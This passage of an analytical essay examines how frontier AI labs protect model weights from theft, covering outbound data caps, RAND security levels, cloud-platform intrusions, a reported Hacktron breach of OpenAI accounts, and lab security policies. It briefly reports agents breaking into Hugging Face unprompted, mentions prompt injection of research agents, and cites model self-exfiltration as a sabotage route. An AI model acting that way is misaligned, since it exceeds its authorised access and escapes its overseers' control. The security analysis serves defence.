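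A cap on outgoing data still helps in that situation. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that language models produce, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than that, whatever the method of attack.

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes 16,000 seconds (about 4.4 hours) at 1 gigabit per second, or 1.6 million seconds (about 18.5 days) at 10 megabits per second.

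A thief may not need a complete copy of the weights. RAND warns that models can still perform well with only 4 bits per weight, and that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. The last column below uses RAND's example of a hardware limit for SL4, which caps total outflow at 5% of the weights' size per year.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 5% of the full size per year |
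|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, 16 bits each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 20 years |
| All the weights, 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the weights, 4 bits each | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 15 months |

RAND therefore recommends setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

The arithmetic also helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about the measure. For this model, the 5% limit is about 3 kilobytes per second, or roughly 500 words of plain text. That might be enough for a research team, but a popular chatbot would need far more. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a way to ease this conflict: text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer could compress the answers and set a lower limit. The most capable model could even give only very short answers to questions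 from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose that hardware enforce the limit on data transfers, so that it works even if nobody notices the theft. They acknowledge that this would make it difficult to train one model across several sites, because any transfer above the limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. Anthropic's 2025 controls were preliminary and relied more on detection. The company wanted to spot and block unusual traffic, and expected to reach limits low enough to make it very hard to copy the weights unnoticed.

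Time limits and data limits work well together because the most a thief can take with one key is the connection's speed multiplied by the key's lifetime. At 10 megabits per second, a thief with a one-hour key can take at most 4.5 gigabytes, or about 0.2% of the example model. Microsoft's link lasted long enough for someone to copy all 38 terabytes at that speed, which would have taken about a year.

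A cap on outgoing data doesn't prevent tampering, since an attacker who replaces a file sends data in. It also can't stop a key from leaking, because a key is tiny. To counter tampering, RAND's SL3 calls for frequently comparing the software that protects the weights with a secure reference copy. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only tested and cryptographically signed code to run on the machines that hold the weights, which should also block a program hidden in a downloaded model file.

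## What the findings imply for frontier labs

No published case in Ben-Sasson's work involved a frontier lab's closed weights. To draw a lesson for the labs from those cases takes an argument, which might run as follows:

1. AI platforms run code they can't trust on machines close to valuable models.
2. Small private teams got through the barriers around that code.
3. Frontier labs keep their weights on similar software, often on rented cloud machines.
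4. So attackers of modest means could threaten those weights, and states could do so more easily.

The evidence about the platforms themselves is good. Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP all ran customers' code, and the Wiz researchers gained access at each that a customer shouldn't have. The teams were small, with five people signing the SAP write-up, for example. Wiz does not appear to have published the hours or money each attack took, so nobody can match the attacks exactly to RAND's classes of attacker. Most of the steps relied on known kinds of mistake, such as internal services that required no login, which suggests a budget far below a state's. The work still took skill, though, and few criminal groups could hire people with Ben-Sasson's record.

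The step from the platforms to the labs is much less secure.

### How far the labs resemble the platforms

Platforms such as Replicate run programs from anyone who signs up, whereas a frontier lab mostly sells answers from its own models. Its customers send text, and the servers that hold the weights don't need to load customers' files. The Wiz team usually started by uploading a malicious model or container, and that step therefore has no direct equivalent against a lab. A lab can also reserve machines for itself, as RAND's SL3 requires, so that it doesn't share them with other tenants.

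Labs still run a lot of code that none of their staff wrote or checked. Chatbots can write and execute programs for users on machines the lab supplies. Engineers also use AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands, and an agent doing research is more useful if it can reach the research machines. An attacker could plant instructions for the agent in a web page or a downloaded package. The agent might also misbehave without any outsider's help, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists eight ways that sabotage by a model could lead to disaster. One is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the company.

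The risk to model weights depends on how close code run by users and research agents gets to them. A lab can run users' programs on a separate network with no route to the model files, but research agents probably work closer to the weights. The labs publish too little about their internal networks for outsiders to tell how strong the separation is.

The labs use some of the same software as the platforms. OpenAI wrote in 2021 that it had expanded a Kubernetes cluster to 7,500 machines for research, and it trains on NVIDIA chips. It also rents computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and others. Anthropic offers Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google DeepMind is in a different position because its parent company owns the data centres and designs many of the chips.

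A lab that uses the same software as these platforms doesn't necessarily share their weaknesses. To exploit the flaws in NVIDIA's toolkit, an attacker had to start a container from an image they had made. Replicate and DigitalOcean let customers do that as part of the service. At a lab, the attacker would first have to get staff to run a malicious image, perhaps by tampering with something they download, or take over an account that could start containers. The large clouds may also isolate customers better than the smaller platforms do. On Azure, escaping from the container gave Ben-Sasson and Riancho no access to other customers. But that isolation didn't prevent the storage leak by Microsoft's own researchers.

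The providers fixed all these flaws, but they still have the difficult job of running untrusted code safely. SAP's and NVIDIA's first patches both fell short, and Hugging Face suffered a similar intrusion two years later.

Published research also gives a distorted picture of how often attacks work. A security company has little reason to publicise failed attempts, and Wiz sells protection against the dangers it describes. Without a count of failures, nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases. This especially weakens the claim about attackers of modest means, because an attack that works once in fifty attempts takes far more resources than one that works every time.

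The public record may also understate real intrusions, since companies can keep them secret. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details about its technologies. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023, but the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024, according to Fortune (2024). It is therefore only somewhat reassuring that no theft of a frontier lab's best weights is publicly known.

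### Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI

In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron AI, a small security company in India, took over the accounts of OpenAI employees and used one account to reach the company's private source code. OpenAI paid them $6,500 through its bug bounty programme, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026).

They started on 23 July with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on outside software called Discourse. The forum used a small program called libheif to decode uploaded pictures in a format common on iPhones. The forum's version had a flaw that let a specially made picture overwrite the program's memory and run commands on the server. A corrected version had existed for about a year. Trent (2026) explains in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* that nobody had treated the correction as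 a security fix, so it never reached the package the forum used.

The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 write an attack, which worked on their own copy of the forum but failed on OpenAI's. The real forum placed its data at random memory addresses, so the attack couldn't predict where to write. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and that the new model quickly found a way around this defence. (Deutscher dates the work to June, but Hacktron's own account, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), puts the account takeovers on 25 July.)

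Control of a forum server would not normally matter much to an AI lab, but a separate mistake in OpenAI's sign-on system made it serious. People who logged in to the forum used the same identity for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the researchers could move from a forum session into those accounts. One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's private code on GitHub. The researchers proved their access without reading anything confidential by telling the employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to the company's main code repository. They then stopped and updated their report. OpenAI fixed its side within 14 hours of the first warning.

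None of these reports describes access to model weights. A code repository is poorly suited to files of several terabytes, so the weights were almost certainly stored elsewhere. But according to Deutscher, people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said that the repository contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". Such secrets are small enough to get past a limit on outgoing data. The code could also have shown a thief how OpenAI stores its weights and which programs are allowed to open them. RAND would count that as progress towards the weights.

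Three researchers worked for about three days, which is less effort than RAND assumes for its second class of attacker, one capable person working for several weeks. The result shows that a team of that size could get an employee's access to a frontier lab's code, so it is better evidence about the labs than anything that happened at Replicate or SAP. It does not show that the security of OpenAI's weights is below SL2, because the researchers never tried to reach them.

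It also suggests that the attacker budgets in RAND's report buy more than they did in 2024. Writing a reliable attack on a program's memory used to take scarce expertise. Trent rightly warns against giving Claude too much credit, since people chose the target, found the outdated software and exploited the faulty sign-on. But when the first model's attack failed on the real forum, the researchers solved this by switching to a newer model.

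Outsiders found a dangerous flaw, reported it and did no harm, so OpenAI might reply that its reward programme worked as intended. According to a notice on Hacktron's website, above Pedhapati and sudi's article *Pwning OpenAI Atlas*, OpenAI is now working with the firm to find more flaws. But the researchers had an incentive to stop at the code repository, whereas a thief would have kept going. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how soon its staff would have noticed a thief.

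### Insiders at the cloud providers

A lab that rents machines also has to trust the people who run them. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy, which at the time promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka reasoned that a lab's weights can't be safer than the data centres that hold them, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all employ skilled engineers with physical control of machines that run Claude. Habryka thought Anthropic probably couldn't stop one of those companies from taking the weights if it tried.

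Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company applies its standard to every environment where it deploys its models, including clouds, and has made no exceptions. Clinton declined to discuss particular partners.

Much of the disagreement is about who counts as an insider. Anthropic's 2025 policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request more access. Anthropic therefore promised to stop a cloud engineer who counts as part of a rival company's espionage team, but not one who counts as a sophisticated insider. Habryka's reading seems more natural when the cloud company itself directs the operation, since its employees don't work for Anthropic. The policy is harder to interpret when one engineer acts alone.

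Clinton made clear what Anthropic intends, but not how it would stop someone who controls the hardware. Anthropic may have good reasons to keep that private. Amazon and Google have strong reasons not to steal from Anthropic, since both have invested billions of dollars in it and other customers would leave a cloud provider that stole from one of them. But these incentives apply to the companies, and would do little to restrain an employee whom a foreign government had bribed or threatened.

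At SL4, RAND recommends confidential computing, which would also shield the weights from the machine's operator. Until a lab uses it everywhere its models run, the security of its weights depends partly on how well another company vets and monitors its staff.

### What the labs have promised

Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in early 2026. The policy makes recommendations for the whole industry and sets out the company's own plans in a separate roadmap. Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports that compare its practice with those recommendations. Its more capable models have a set of protections called ASL-3, which include controls against the theft of weights. In the February report, these protections covered Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, while Claude Sonnet 4 and weaker models had a less extensive set. When Anthropic introduced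 ASL-3 in May 2025, it aimed to stop theft by criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees, but not by the most capable states. That aim is close to RAND's SL3, but with a large exception for insiders who work with the weights.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security when a model reaches "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It describes general practices, such as layered defences, restricted access and outside audits, but doesn't commit to one of RAND's security levels. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must halt further development until the company has specified a sufficient security standard.

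**Google DeepMind** refers directly to RAND's security levels in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The company presents these as recommendations for the whole field, since one developer's precautions achieve less if a thief can take a similar model from another.

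These promises are hard to compare, and only Google DeepMind's lets an outsider look up the measures in RAND's list. OpenAI's leaves the company the most room to decide what is enough. All three companies wrote their own rules and can revise them. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its policy on insiders in May 2025, shortly before it put ASL-3 into effect.

California now gives such promises some legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The law's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by outsiders or their own staff. The law also forbids materially false statements about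 compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security. A company that promised SL2 and delivered it would comply, even if theft of its model could be disastrous. The duty to report incidents is also narrow, because unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A state could secretly copy a model and keep it for later use, which might not hurt anyone for years. Hacktron's break-in, which reached code and hurt nobody, would not qualify on that ground.

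### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and that the government should require it. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

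Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a serious limitation because SL3 depends on details such as how many people may copy the weights and what software controls employees' access to the files. An assessor who can't inspect those systems has to rely on interviews, public documents and inference. The assessors could have missed good defences as well as weaknesses like the one in OpenAI's sign-on system, which would have been hard to see from a description of OpenAI's policies.

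This evidence therefore seems too coarse to distinguish a lab at SL3 from one just below it. The distinction matters in practice because SL3 is the first level designed to stop organised criminals and ordinary insiders. A lab slightly below SL3 might have a gap that such attackers could exploit, or it might only have unfinished paperwork, and the published accounts don't show which.

Anthropic describes its security against states much as its critics do. According to Faisal's account of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concedes that its security is not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It classes sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the necessary standard and that it is investing heavily to reach it. Claude Opus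 4 came out in May 2025, so the admission covers every more capable model Anthropic has released since.

"Out of scope" means that Anthropic doesn't claim it could stop a determined attempt by a state. Such an attempt could still fail, because the state would have to get past the defences that Anthropic built against criminals, and limits on outgoing data slow down every thief. But even a perfect score at SL3 would give little assurance against a capable state.

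The argument from the platforms is therefore stronger for states than for attackers with modest resources. It is hardly needed for states, because a lab has already conceded that it and its competitors are vulnerable to them. Hacktron showed that a small team can get through a frontier lab's outer defences within days, but no published case shows whether such a team could get past the next barrier. A lab could test this directly by allowing skilled outsiders to continue from an employee's account towards the weights, and reporting how far they got.
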